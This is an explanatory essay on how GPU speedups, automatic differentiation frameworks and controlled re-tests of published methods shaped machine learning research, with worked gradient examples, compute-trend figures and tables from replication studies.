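Tuned CPU code is the right baseline for comparing the chips, but the time researchers saved is better measured against the code they would have run. In 2015, that was often standard Caffe, so a typical user who moved to a GPU got results about eight times sooner. A good part of that gain came from software, since skilled programmers had put more work into the GPU version. Optimizing software also helped outside training. In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao made a speech recognition system run ten times faster than an unoptimized version on the same kind of CPU. Researchers without a GPU could have had part of its speed advantage if someone had written and shared optimized CPU code.

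Hadjis and colleagues calculated that training on the eight-core machine cost 2.6 times as much as on the GPU, even with their faster code. At those prices, a group with a fixed budget could do 2.6 times as much training on the GPU.

### What a tenfold cut does to a month of experiments

Suppose a researcher has one machine, each training run takes five days, and studying the results and setting up the next run takes half a day. The researcher can complete about 5.5 runs in a 30-day month. If a GPU cuts each run to half a day, the researcher can complete 30. Each run is ten times faster, but the researcher completes only 5.5 times as many because the half day of work between runs has not changed. If a fair test of one new idea needs 12 runs, the researcher goes from finishing less than half a test per month to finishing two and a half.

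If the researcher also switches to a model that needs five times as much computation, each run takes two and a half days and each cycle takes three days, so the researcher can do ten runs in a month. The larger model uses up most of the speedup, and the number of experiments less than doubles.

Researchers often used faster GPUs to train larger networks rather than to run more experiments. One reason is that larger networks kept getting better results. The smallest network that Cireşan and colleagues tried, with 1.3 million weights, had an error rate of 0.49% after 23 hours. The one with 12 million weights reached a record 0.35% after 114.5 hours. Their networks could get below 1% error in under two hours, so they could have run more than 50 quick experiments in the time they took to train the best one. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could improve their results just by waiting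 for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

Another reason is that people get used to a certain wait. Iandola and colleagues quoted a talk in which Jeff Dean of Google described a "patience threshold": researchers will tolerate a run of several days, or at most about a week. If researchers choose the largest model they can train within that limit, faster hardware lets them train a larger model but leaves the wait about the same. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that AlexNet's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by the training time they were willing to tolerate.

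Training could still take weeks after researchers moved to GPUs. Raina and colleagues complained in 2009 that training could take weeks on a CPU, and Iandola and colleagues reported in 2015 that GoogLeNet, a more accurate successor to AlexNet, could take weeks on a modern GPU. Iandola's group split each batch across 128 GPUs and trained GoogLeNet 47 times faster than on one. The run used about 2.7 times as much GPU time in total because the GPUs had to exchange gradients after every batch. Splitting training this way shortens the wait but takes more computation, so it adds to the growth in computing without adding any experiments.

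### Growth in training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) reviews earlier estimates of how fast it grew. Between 1959 and 2012, it doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. For 2012 to 2018, Amodei and Hernandez found from 15 systems that it doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year.

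Larger collections of models show slower recent growth in training compute, though still much faster than before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that it grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI revised this to 4.1 times a year (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6) after tripling the number of estimates in the database. Its page on models since 2010 gives 4.4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports fivefold growth a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

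Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations and that training GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 660,000 times as many. At the old rate of doubling every two years, the number would have grown about 14-fold in the seven and a half years between them.

Individual compute estimates can be far off. One study that Sevilla and colleagues reviewed put GPT-3 at only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. In Epoch AI's current table, the ratio is almost 480. The earlier comparison would imply that growth almost stopped after 2017. The long-run trend is more reliable because it rests on hundreds of models, and no plausible error in a few of them would turn fourfold growth into 1.4-fold growth.

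Training compute began growing faster around when researchers moved neural networks to GPUs, but the move explains only a small part of that growth. Switching from a CPU to a GPU gives a one-time speedup. A 40-fold speedup equals about two and a half years of growth at 4.4 times a year, and a fourfold speedup equals less than one year. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending, and better hardware contributed less. Developers used more chips at once and trained for longer. GPUs may still have started the increase in spending, because AlexNet's win gave companies a reason to invest.

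GPU speedups are not algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a fixed result. A GPU performs the same operations faster. Cireşan and colleagues got a better score on digits by running an old algorithm for longer, so their work counts as growth in training compute. AlexNet contains a clear example of algorithmic progress, artificial neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In a small test, a network built from them needed about a sixth as many training steps to reach the same training error as one built from the standard neurons of the time, a gain that would have held on any chip. A chart of improving models can look the same whether researchers found better methods or bought more GPUs.

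### The hardware lottery

GPUs may also have influenced which methods researchers found. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that some ideas win because they suit the hardware and software of their time, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, but they did not take over until researchers had chips that could run them at scale. An idea that suits no current chip may look like a failure, and researchers may abandon it. Hooker cites the capsule network, an alternative image-recognition design whose operations ran poorly on the chips researchers were using.

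Timings from Raina and colleagues show that the choice of chip can change which model design is faster. Besides fully connected models, they tested one in which each group of units connects to only a small patch of the image. On the CPU, a patch model with 54 million parameters ran about twice as fast as the fully connected model with 45 million. On the GPU, the patch model took almost four times as long as the fully connected one, because it needed many small matrix operations instead of a few large ones.

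A GTX 580 had only 3 GB of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet across two cards and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. People later studied this hardware workaround as a network design.

Suiting the hardware is partly a real merit, because many slow cores do more arithmetic per watt than a few fast ones. A method that can use cheap parallel arithmetic will therefore learn more from the same budget, and this would be true even if video games had never created a market for graphics cards. Researchers can also adapt ideas that fit the hardware badly. The usual algorithms for sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few basic patterns, were hard to run in parallel. Raina and colleagues designed a new one that updates all the coefficients of an image at once, and it ran 5 to 15 times faster than the earlier CPU code. Finally, the results of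 Lee and colleagues imply that being suited to GPUs was worth a factor of about 3 or 4 over a well-tuned CPU. A much better idea that didn't suit GPUs could overcome that disadvantage.

This reply is convincing for matrix multiplication in general but less so for the choices that individual researchers faced. In 2010, few researchers had well-tuned CPU code or the time to redesign an algorithm for a GPU, and an idea that ran ten times slower than its rival got about a tenth as many trials. Published speedups are biased in the same way because people mostly timed designs they had managed to run well on a GPU. The average benchmark therefore probably overstates how much GPUs helped with the full range of ideas researchers might have tried.

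## Usage records: how automatic differentiation changed the writing of models

While GPUs shortened training runs, frameworks shortened the work that comes before a run, mainly by computing gradients automatically. Framework developers published many speed benchmarks but hardly ever timed researchers, so the evidence for this saving is indirect. It consists of the calculations that people no longer do by hand, counts of the papers that mention each framework, and the kinds of network that people went on to try.

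### Deriving a gradient by hand

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state, usually a list of numbers, from each step to the next. Many recurrent networks have gates, values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep. A toy version has a single number as its state, one gate, and two weights, *a* and *b*:

*g*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*a* × *x*<sub>t</sub> + *b* × *h*<sub>t−1</sub>)

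*h*<sub>t</sub> = *g*<sub>t</sub> × *h*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − *g*<sub>t</sub>) × *x*<sub>t</sub>

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the input at step *t*, *h*<sub>t</sub> is the state and *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gate. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. If *a* = −1, *b* = 2, the state starts at 1, and the inputs are 2 and then 3, the gate is 0.5 at both steps and the state goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. If the correct answer is 0.25, the squared error is 4.

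To find the gradient, a researcher works backward from the error. Write *D*(*q*) for how much the loss changes when some quantity *q* rises slightly, and *u*<sub>t</sub> for the sum inside the sigmoid. The chain rule gives:

1. *D*(*h*) at the last step = 2 × (*h* − target)
2. *D*(*u*<sub>t</sub>) = *D*(*h*<sub>t</sub>) × (*h*<sub>t−1</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>) × *g*<sub>t</sub> × (1 − *g*<sub>t</sub>)
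3. *D*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>) = *D*(*h*<sub>t</sub>) × *g*<sub>t</sub> + *D*(*u*<sub>t</sub>) × *b*
4. *D*(*a*) = the sum over all steps of *D*(*u*<sub>t</sub>) × *x*<sub>t</sub>, and *D*(*b*) = the sum of *D*(*u*<sub>t</sub>) × *h*<sub>t−1</sub>

Equation 3 has two terms because the old state affects the new one both directly and through the gate. In the example, the terms are 2 and −3, and the final gradient is −4 for *a* and −2 for *b*. Someone who forgets the second term gets −5.5 and −2.75. These have the right sign, so the network would still learn, but less well, and the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

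Researchers therefore checked their derivations numerically. If *a* rises from −1 to −0.999, the loss falls from 4 to 3.996. Dividing the change of −0.004 by 0.001 gives −4, which matches the derived value. The check takes at least one extra run of the network per weight, so it suits only small networks. It also needs a carefully chosen step size. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, explain that a large step makes the approximation crude, while a tiny one lets rounding errors swamp the difference.

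Real layers have much more complicated gradients than the toy layer. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network from the 1990s with a memory cell and three gates. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard version in full, with ten equations for the forward pass and 15 separate weight arrays. The gradient with respect to the memory cell alone has five terms, three of them from the next time step. The LSTM's inventors trained it on an approximate gradient that left out most of the paths back through time. Graves and Schmidhuber later published the full gradient, which Greff and colleagues say made implementations more reliable because people could check them numerically.

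In PyTorch the toy layer and its gradient take six lines:

```python
h = h0
for x in inputs:
    g = torch.sigmoid(a * x + b * h)
    h = g * h + (1 - g) * x
loss = (h - target) ** 2
loss.backward()
```

The first five lines calculate the loss, which the researcher had to code anyway. The last line replaces the four equations, the code for them and the numerical check. It stores −4 alongside *a* and −2 alongside *b*. The 2010 Theano paper has an equivalent, a single call that takes the loss and a list of weights and returns the gradients. To add a second gate, the researcher now changes only the lines inside the loop. Researchers still derive some derivatives by hand, because anyone who adds a new elementary operation to PyTorch has to supply its derivative.

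### How reverse-mode differentiation works

That last line uses reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Any numerical program runs as a sequence of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and sigmoids. The framework's developers code the derivative of each operation once.

During the forward pass, the framework records every operation, its inputs and its result. The backward pass starts at the loss, whose sensitivity to itself is 1, and goes through the record in reverse order. At each operation, the framework multiplies the sensitivity of the result by the operation's own derivative and passes the product to the inputs. If the program used a value twice, the framework adds the two contributions. For the second step of the toy layer, the record looks like this:

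| Operation | Value (calculated downward) | Sensitivity of the loss (calculated upward) |
|---|---|---|
| *h*<sub>1</sub>, from the first step | 1.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| *p* = *a* × *x*<sub>2</sub> | −3 | −1.5 |
| *q* = *b* × *h*<sub>1</sub> | 3 | −1.5 |
| *u* = *p* + *q* | 0 | −1.5 |
| *g* = σ(*u*) | 0.5 | 6 − 12 = −6 |
| *r* = *g* × *h*<sub>1</sub> | 0.75 | 4 |
| *s* = (1 − *g*) × *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1.5 | 4 |
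| *h*<sub>2</sub> = *r* + *s* | 2.25 | 4 |
| loss = (*h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.25)² | 4 | 1 |

The state *h*<sub>1</sub> went into both *q* and *r*, so its gradient is the sum of −3 from one and 2 from the other. A tired researcher working by hand might forget one of these terms, but the software includes both because it recorded both uses. The framework then computes the gradients for the first step in the same way.

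Reverse-mode automatic differentiation computes the gradient for every weight in a single backward pass. According to Baydin and colleagues, the whole calculation typically takes two to three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and always less than six times, however many weights there are. In their test on a function of 50 variables, estimating the gradient numerically took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the function, while reverse mode took 1.96 times as long. With a million weights, the numerical method would need about a million forward passes for every update. Reverse mode uses more memory, however, because the framework has to keep the values recorded in the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them.

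Backpropagation is reverse-mode automatic differentiation applied to a neural network's loss. A careful programmer who coded backpropagation by hand in 2005 got the same gradient as automatic differentiation would, with about the same amount of computation. Automatic differentiation saved programmers this labor and removed a source of bugs, but it did not improve the training algorithm.

### Why machine learning took it up late

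Automatic differentiation was already old when machine learning researchers embraced it. Baydin and colleagues credit Speelpenning with the first program that performed the reverse-mode transformation automatically, in 1980. Engineers and atmospheric scientists used such tools for years. Neural network researchers also had early versions in SN, a system from 1988, and its successor Lush, which both combined a general programming language with automatic differentiation. Yet in 2014, *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, by Baydin and Pearlmutter, still reported that practitioners in machine learning and other fields "make scant use of available tools". The survey by Baydin and colleagues, revised until 2018, describes machine learning and automatic differentiation as fields that were largely unaware of each other and sometimes rediscovered each other's results.

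If hand derivation had been the main obstacle for researchers, they would probably have looked harder for an alternative in those thirty years. Baydin and colleagues, who build automatic differentiation software themselves, blame misconceptions about the technique, such as confusing it with numerical differentiation. Another plausible explanation is that derivation became a burden only when GPUs made many different designs worth training. Theano offered both automatic gradients and GPU speed, so its uptake can't show whether researchers would have adopted automatic gradients alone. In The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, Horace He, then a student at Cornell, notes that 11 papers at the ICML conference used Autograd, a Python library with automatic differentiation but no GPU support. This is a small hint that at least some researchers wanted automatic gradients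 enough to do without a GPU.

### Static and dynamic graphs

Theano, Caffe and the first version of TensorFlow had the user define a calculation before running it. The framework built a static graph, which is a record of the operations, once and reused it on different data. Having the whole graph in advance allows a framework to merge operations, drop unnecessary ones and plan which device runs what. However, static graphs make loops and branches harder to write. A Python `for` loop runs while the user is building the graph, not while the graph is processing data, so a network that treats each sentence differently needs special operations. TensorFlow's Switch and Merge operations, for example, steer data down one path or another inside the graph.

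On each pass through the training loop, PyTorch builds a new graph, called a dynamic graph, from the operations the program executes. In the six-line example, `inputs` can therefore hold two numbers on one pass and fifty on the next. Rebuilding the graph each time slows the program somewhat. In PyTorch's first year, its developers cut this overhead from more than 10 microseconds per operation to as little as 1, after the developers of a rival framework showed that theirs was much faster on small language models.

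Chainer and DyNet offered dynamic graphs before PyTorch did, and some users wanted them. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that some TensorFlow users had "begun to chafe" at static graphs, especially for deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. TensorFlow and PyTorch later became more alike. TensorFlow 2.0 made immediate execution the default, and PyTorch added a way to turn a program into a static graph for use in products.

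### What the framework papers measured

Theano's developers reported in 2010 that common machine learning algorithms ran 1.6 to 7.5 times faster in Theano than in the alternatives on a CPU, and 6.5 to 44 times faster on a GPU. The 44-fold figure compares training a small network on the GPU with training it in Torch 5, a CPU library whose author told them he had designed it for flexibility, not speed. They also limited the CPU programs to one thread and ran them in double precision, while the GPU used single precision. Much of the gap therefore comes from the slow baseline, as in the early GPU benchmarks.

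Abadi and colleagues cited an independent benchmark in which one training step of AlexNet took 81 milliseconds in TensorFlow, 81 in Torch and 324 in Caffe. They also showed how TensorFlow scaled to 200 GPUs, and explained that they were measuring system performance, not how long a model takes to reach a given accuracy. Paszke and colleagues found that PyTorch's speed was within 17% of the fastest framework's on six models. They attributed the similarity to the NVIDIA libraries that all the frameworks use for the heavy arithmetic.

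These benchmarks time the part of the work that frameworks changed least. Paszke and colleagues wrote that ease of use "is hard to measure" and counted mentions of frameworks in papers instead. The closest thing to evidence about researchers' time is Abadi and colleagues' account of DistBelief, Google's earlier system. Trying a new update rule in DistBelief, such as momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients, meant modifying C++ code on the machines that held the weights, which most users could not do. TensorFlow users built momentum and at least five other update rules without changing the system's internals.

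Researchers still had to build and debug the model itself. When Abadi and colleagues moved Google's image classifier Inception to TensorFlow, they had to assemble and debug a graph of 36,000 operations. They advised others to start with a small network, and to turn learning off and check that the old and new systems produced the same loss. Automatic differentiation guarantees the correct gradient of the program as written, so if the forward pass contains a mistake, the result is the correct gradient of the wrong function.

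Automatic differentiation probably saved an ordinary project only a modest amount of time. If deriving, coding and checking gradients took 5 days out of 60, removing all of that work would make the project 1.09 times faster. The 5 days are a guess, and no framework paper gives a better number.

### Counting the users

He scraped the papers from the main conferences in computer vision (CVPR), language (NAACL and ACL), and general machine learning (ICLR and ICML), and sorted them by which framework they mentioned.

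| Conference | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
| ACL | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |

Horace He left out papers that mentioned both frameworks and papers with authors from Google or Facebook, the companies that made them. The 69% share that The Gradient gives PyTorch at the 2019 CVPR conference is therefore a share of the papers that named one of the two frameworks, not of all papers. PyTorch's own ICLR count for 2018 found 87 submissions that used PyTorch and 228 that used TensorFlow. These totals are about four times He's because the count included rejected papers and made no exclusions. PyTorch's share is similar in both, at 28% in its own count and 31% in He's.

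Researchers clearly switched to PyTorch quickly, but papers mention software for several reasons, including to describe a rival method's code. More importantly, TensorFlow and the other frameworks that people left also had automatic differentiation, so PyTorch's rise reflects a move from one labor-saving tool to another. Researchers had mostly moved from hand-coded to automatic gradients earlier, when fewer papers named their software. Across the five conferences, the number of papers naming TensorFlow or PyTorch rose from 445 to 873 in one year, probably partly because the conferences grew and researchers switched from other frameworks.

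A framework's popularity also attracts more users. He argued that researchers would stay with PyTorch because their collaborators used it and because they could find other people's code for it. A researcher who switches for those reasons may well save time, but because of shared code rather than a better tool. He also argued that researchers are limited by how quickly they can implement new ideas, and that a 10% faster run doesn't matter to them. He had interned on the PyTorch team for a summer but wrote the article independently.

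### Did researchers try more designs?

If deriving gradients by hand held people back, they should have tried more network designs once software did it for them. Two large studies from 2015 bear on this. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) describes a program that searched for new recurrent layers. The program stored each design as a graph of the kind Theano uses and kept a list of the 100 best. At each step it either tested a listed design further or altered one at random, for example by swapping an addition for a multiplication or removing a part. A network with a new design first had to memorize five symbols and repeat them. About 1,000 of 10,000 designs passed, and the program tried each of those with 220 training settings on average.

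Nobody could have done this with hand-derived gradients. At one day per design, deriving 10,000 of them would take 40 years of working days.

The best designs that Jozefowicz and colleagues tested beat the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler gated layer, on some tasks but not all. They also closed most of the gap between the LSTM and its rivals by starting one of the LSTM's gates nearly open, which other researchers had recommended in 2000. Controlled re-tests are needed to show whether the wave of new designs brought real gains.

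Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with a single change, on speech, handwriting and music. They ran each combination of layer and task 200 times with random settings, for 5,400 runs in all. Each run took about a day on one processor, so the study used 15 years of processor time, or about six weeks on their 128 processors. No variant was significantly better than the standard layer. Most of the variants remove or simplify one part, so a patient researcher could have derived all eight gradients by hand. Tuning each variant fairly took the most time, and automatic differentiation does not help with that.

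Dynamic graphs also made it easier to write networks whose structure varies with the input. Baydin and colleagues point to networks that read and write an external memory, trainable versions of stacks and queues, and libraries for probabilistic models built on PyTorch. They observed a growing number of these but did not count them, and some predate PyTorch.

However, researchers invented many of the most important designs without modern frameworks. Fukushima and Miyake described a convolutional network in 1982, and LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in the late 1980s. The LSTM dates from 1995. Its forget gate, which Greff and colleagues found to be one of its two most critical parts, dates from around 2000. Slow chips then held back convolutional networks, and automatic gradients would not have shortened that delay much.

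But this list of early inventions is also biased, because it contains only the ideas that somebody thought worth weeks of algebra. Nobody recorded the designs that researchers dropped because the gradient looked too tedious to derive. It seems that deriving gradients by hand rarely stopped a determined inventor with one good idea, but ruled out trying thousands of mediocre ones to see which worked.

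### Do frameworks narrow research?

Frameworks may also have made some ideas harder to pursue. Their operations call libraries that experts have tuned for particular chips, and an idea that needs a different operation doesn't benefit from that tuning. One finding is that existing GPU versions of capsule networks ran about 100 times slower than an ideal implementation would. Part of the slowness that looks like a poor fit with the hardware therefore comes from missing software.

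*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured how well frameworks carry over between chips. It sampled about 65 functions from each of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Google's JAX, taking the 20 most used and a random selection of the rest, and ran each framework's own tests on a GPU and on a TPU, Google's machine learning chip. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests. On the GPU, 22% of the TensorFlow functions did. Only 2 to 3% of the JAX functions failed on each chip. Among the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU.

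A typical network would slow down less than these figures suggest. Sorting, one of the extreme cases, went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, while PyTorch's standard image convolution, which accounts for most of the computation in an image classifier, took only 1.5 times as long. The 44% also includes 27% that failed only some of their tests. Mince and colleagues also compare frameworks with full portability rather than with earlier methods such as hand-written CUDA code, which would not have run on a TPU at all.

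Kahn, Pratap and colleagues (2022), in *Flashlight*, argue that PyTorch and TensorFlow have become so large that changing how they work is slow and difficult, which has left them "entrenched" in their existing ways of operating. Researchers who want to test a new way of managing memory or scheduling calculations must build a separate tool or fit the idea into an existing framework. Most of the team worked at Facebook, where PyTorch was developed, and they were presenting a small alternative framework, so they had inside knowledge but also something to promote. They do not dispute that frameworks help ordinary users, and they write that easier frameworks reduce the engineering burden on researchers.

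A framework can make both conventional and unusual designs faster to implement and still lead researchers to choose unusual ones less often. Suppose a conventional design and an unusual one each took ten days to implement by hand, and a framework cuts the conventional one to a day and the unusual one to eight. The unusual design now takes eight times as long as the conventional one, so a researcher with a deadline will pick the conventional one more often than before.

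## Controlled re-tests: did more architecture experiments bring real gains?

Once frameworks computed gradients automatically, trying a new layer or loss function could take an afternoon, and researchers published many of both, usually reporting an improvement. To check these reports in a controlled re-test, researchers put many published methods into one codebase with the same data, network size and scoring. They give each method the same number of attempts at choosing its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, that training does not adjust. Then they train the best version of each method several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. A method's advantage counts as real if it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds.

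Inventors rarely compare methods this way. They tune their own method but often copy their rivals' scores from earlier publications that used different code. They also understand their own method better, so they may tune it more successfully, which *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) calls a "familiarity advantage".

### Language models and image generators

A language model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 60 means that it is as uncertain as if it had to pick among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two newer layers. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other was the NAS cell, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Google's automatic tuner set six or seven hyperparameters for each model, and needed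 about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. These are the scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

| Layer | Perplexity published earlier | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

With the new tuning, the LSTM, the oldest layer, went from last place to first. Changing the random seed moved perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable, so the LSTM's lead is small but probably real. The recurrent highway network gained much less from the new tuning, probably because its inventors had already tuned it well.

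Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, re-tested seven loss functions for training generative adversarial networks (GANs) to produce images. They used the same network design throughout, tried 100 random settings per loss on each of four data sets, and retrained the best version 50 times. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one GPU. They found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the one GANs' inventors had recommended. With enough tuning, a worse loss could beat a better one that had been tuned only a little.

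Their scores, which measure how far generated images are from real ones, favor the newer methods more than that conclusion suggests. One newer loss, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average score than the original on all four data sets. The gap was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) and large on faces (41.3 against 55.0). But the best loss on faces, a modified Wasserstein GAN with a score of 30.0, was the worst of the seven on digits, so a test on faces alone would have overstated its advantage.

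### Recommenders and image search

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined neural networks that recommend a short list of items to each user. They found 18 such methods at leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 but could reproduce the results of only seven. They ran those seven with the inventors' settings and tried 35 settings for each of several simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but beat a well-tuned linear method from 2011 on only some measures.

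On one data set, recommending the same popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, against 42% for the neural method. Another method had a huge lead on the test data its inventors shared, but those data did not look like a random sample. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, the lead disappeared. They called such results "phantom progress". A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

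Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. Many papers on newer methods reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tuned 14 methods for 50 rounds each and averaged ten final runs. The contrastive loss had the highest average accuracy on bird photographs, where the nearest match showed the right species 68.1% of the time. The best newer method beat it by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products.

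The old loss had scored poorly for reasons unrelated to its design. Researchers kept citing low scores that seem to come from a 2016 implementation, which used only a small fraction of the available image pairs in each batch. Some researchers who proposed new methods also started from a stronger pretrained network than competing methods had used. Most tuned their methods on the test images, which inflates the final score.

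### Transformer modifications

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tried more than 40 changes to the Transformer in a single Google codebase, mostly on models with about 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Gains from that last group may depend on details of the code.

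Unlike the other four re-tests, this one held the hyperparameters fixed, because Narang and colleagues argued that a useful change should work without special tuning. That choice could hide real gains, since settings that suit the baseline may not suit a new design. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) makes the same point about update rules. Narang's team did try 25 settings for one variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the baseline's 2.182. Tuning one variant is weak evidence about the other forty, however. The team also asked the inventors of 12 changes to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct, which makes coding errors an unlikely explanation for the results.

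### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most developers of language models have used AdamW, and inventors of alternatives have typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, measured by how much training is needed to reach the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. By changing only the step size, they made AdamW up to twice as fast in a recipe that many inventors had used as their baseline. Many of the claimed twofold gains could therefore come from a badly tuned baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for the largest model.

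Careful re-tests can also disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked some of the same optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to its smaller batches. Results also depend on whether researchers hold data or training time equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon, one of its strongest rivals. With equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language models, because the standard Muon code spent more than half its time computing updates, but Muon stayed ahead on image models. The models were small, and faster code would narrow the gap in running time.

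Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated Narang's experiment with 19 newer changes to a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Across three seeds, the baseline averaged 48.29% accuracy on 12 language tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes beat it by more than two standard deviations. Only two passed a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each change when more changes are tested. One of those then failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

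Zhao and colleagues' larger runs also suggest that the correction was too strict. Seven promising changes finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, several times the noise measured on the smaller model. However, they ran the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run would make all seven changes look better than they are.

Noise is a much bigger problem when the test is small. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested models trained with reinforcement learning to solve math problems. One popular test had 30 questions, so one answer changed the score by more than 3 points, and scores varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds. The gains reported for small models fell entirely within the starting model's range of random variation.

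### The best of 20 useless variants

Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants that all have the same true accuracy as the baseline, 48.29%. Each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, as in Zhao's baseline. The researcher runs each variant once and reports the best result.

The average variant scores 48.29%, but the best of 20 will on average score 1.87 standard deviations higher by luck alone. That is 0.39 points, so the winner scores about 48.68% and the paper reports the difference as a gain. If somebody runs the winner again, its expected gain is zero.

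| Useless variants tried | Expected gain of the best one (points) | Chance that at least one beats the baseline by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.39 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 90% |

The same thing happens when 20 research groups try one variant each and only the lucky group publishes. It can happen on leaderboards too. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and publish only the best.

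Averaging 16 runs per variant cuts the noise in each average to a quarter and the expected false gain to 0.10 points, but it takes 16 times the computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when scores vary by 5 points from seed to seed, a fair comparison needs 16 runs per method to confirm a 5-point gain and about 99 to confirm a 2-point gain. Frameworks made variants less work to write but did not reduce the computation needed to run them, so researchers had a reason to run 20 variants once each instead of one variant 20 times.

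Trying 50 settings for a new layer and only 5 for the old one adds a second false gain. If both layers' scores follow the same bell curve, the best of 50 settings is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 is 1.16 above it. Giving both layers the same number of trials removes most of this bias, but that number has to be large enough. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that a search often finds good settings well before the ranking of the methods settles, and suggests 25 to 50 trials as a compromise.

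### Do false gains grow faster than real ones?

Running more experiments produces more false gains but also more real ones. Which grows faster depends on the quality of the extra ideas. Suppose a researcher used to test only the 20 most promising ideas, four of which truly add 0.42 points, or two standard deviations. The researcher claims a gain if a single run beats the baseline by at least 0.42 points. A real improvement passes half the time and a useless idea passes 2.3% of the time, so on average the researcher claims two real gains and about 0.4 false ones.

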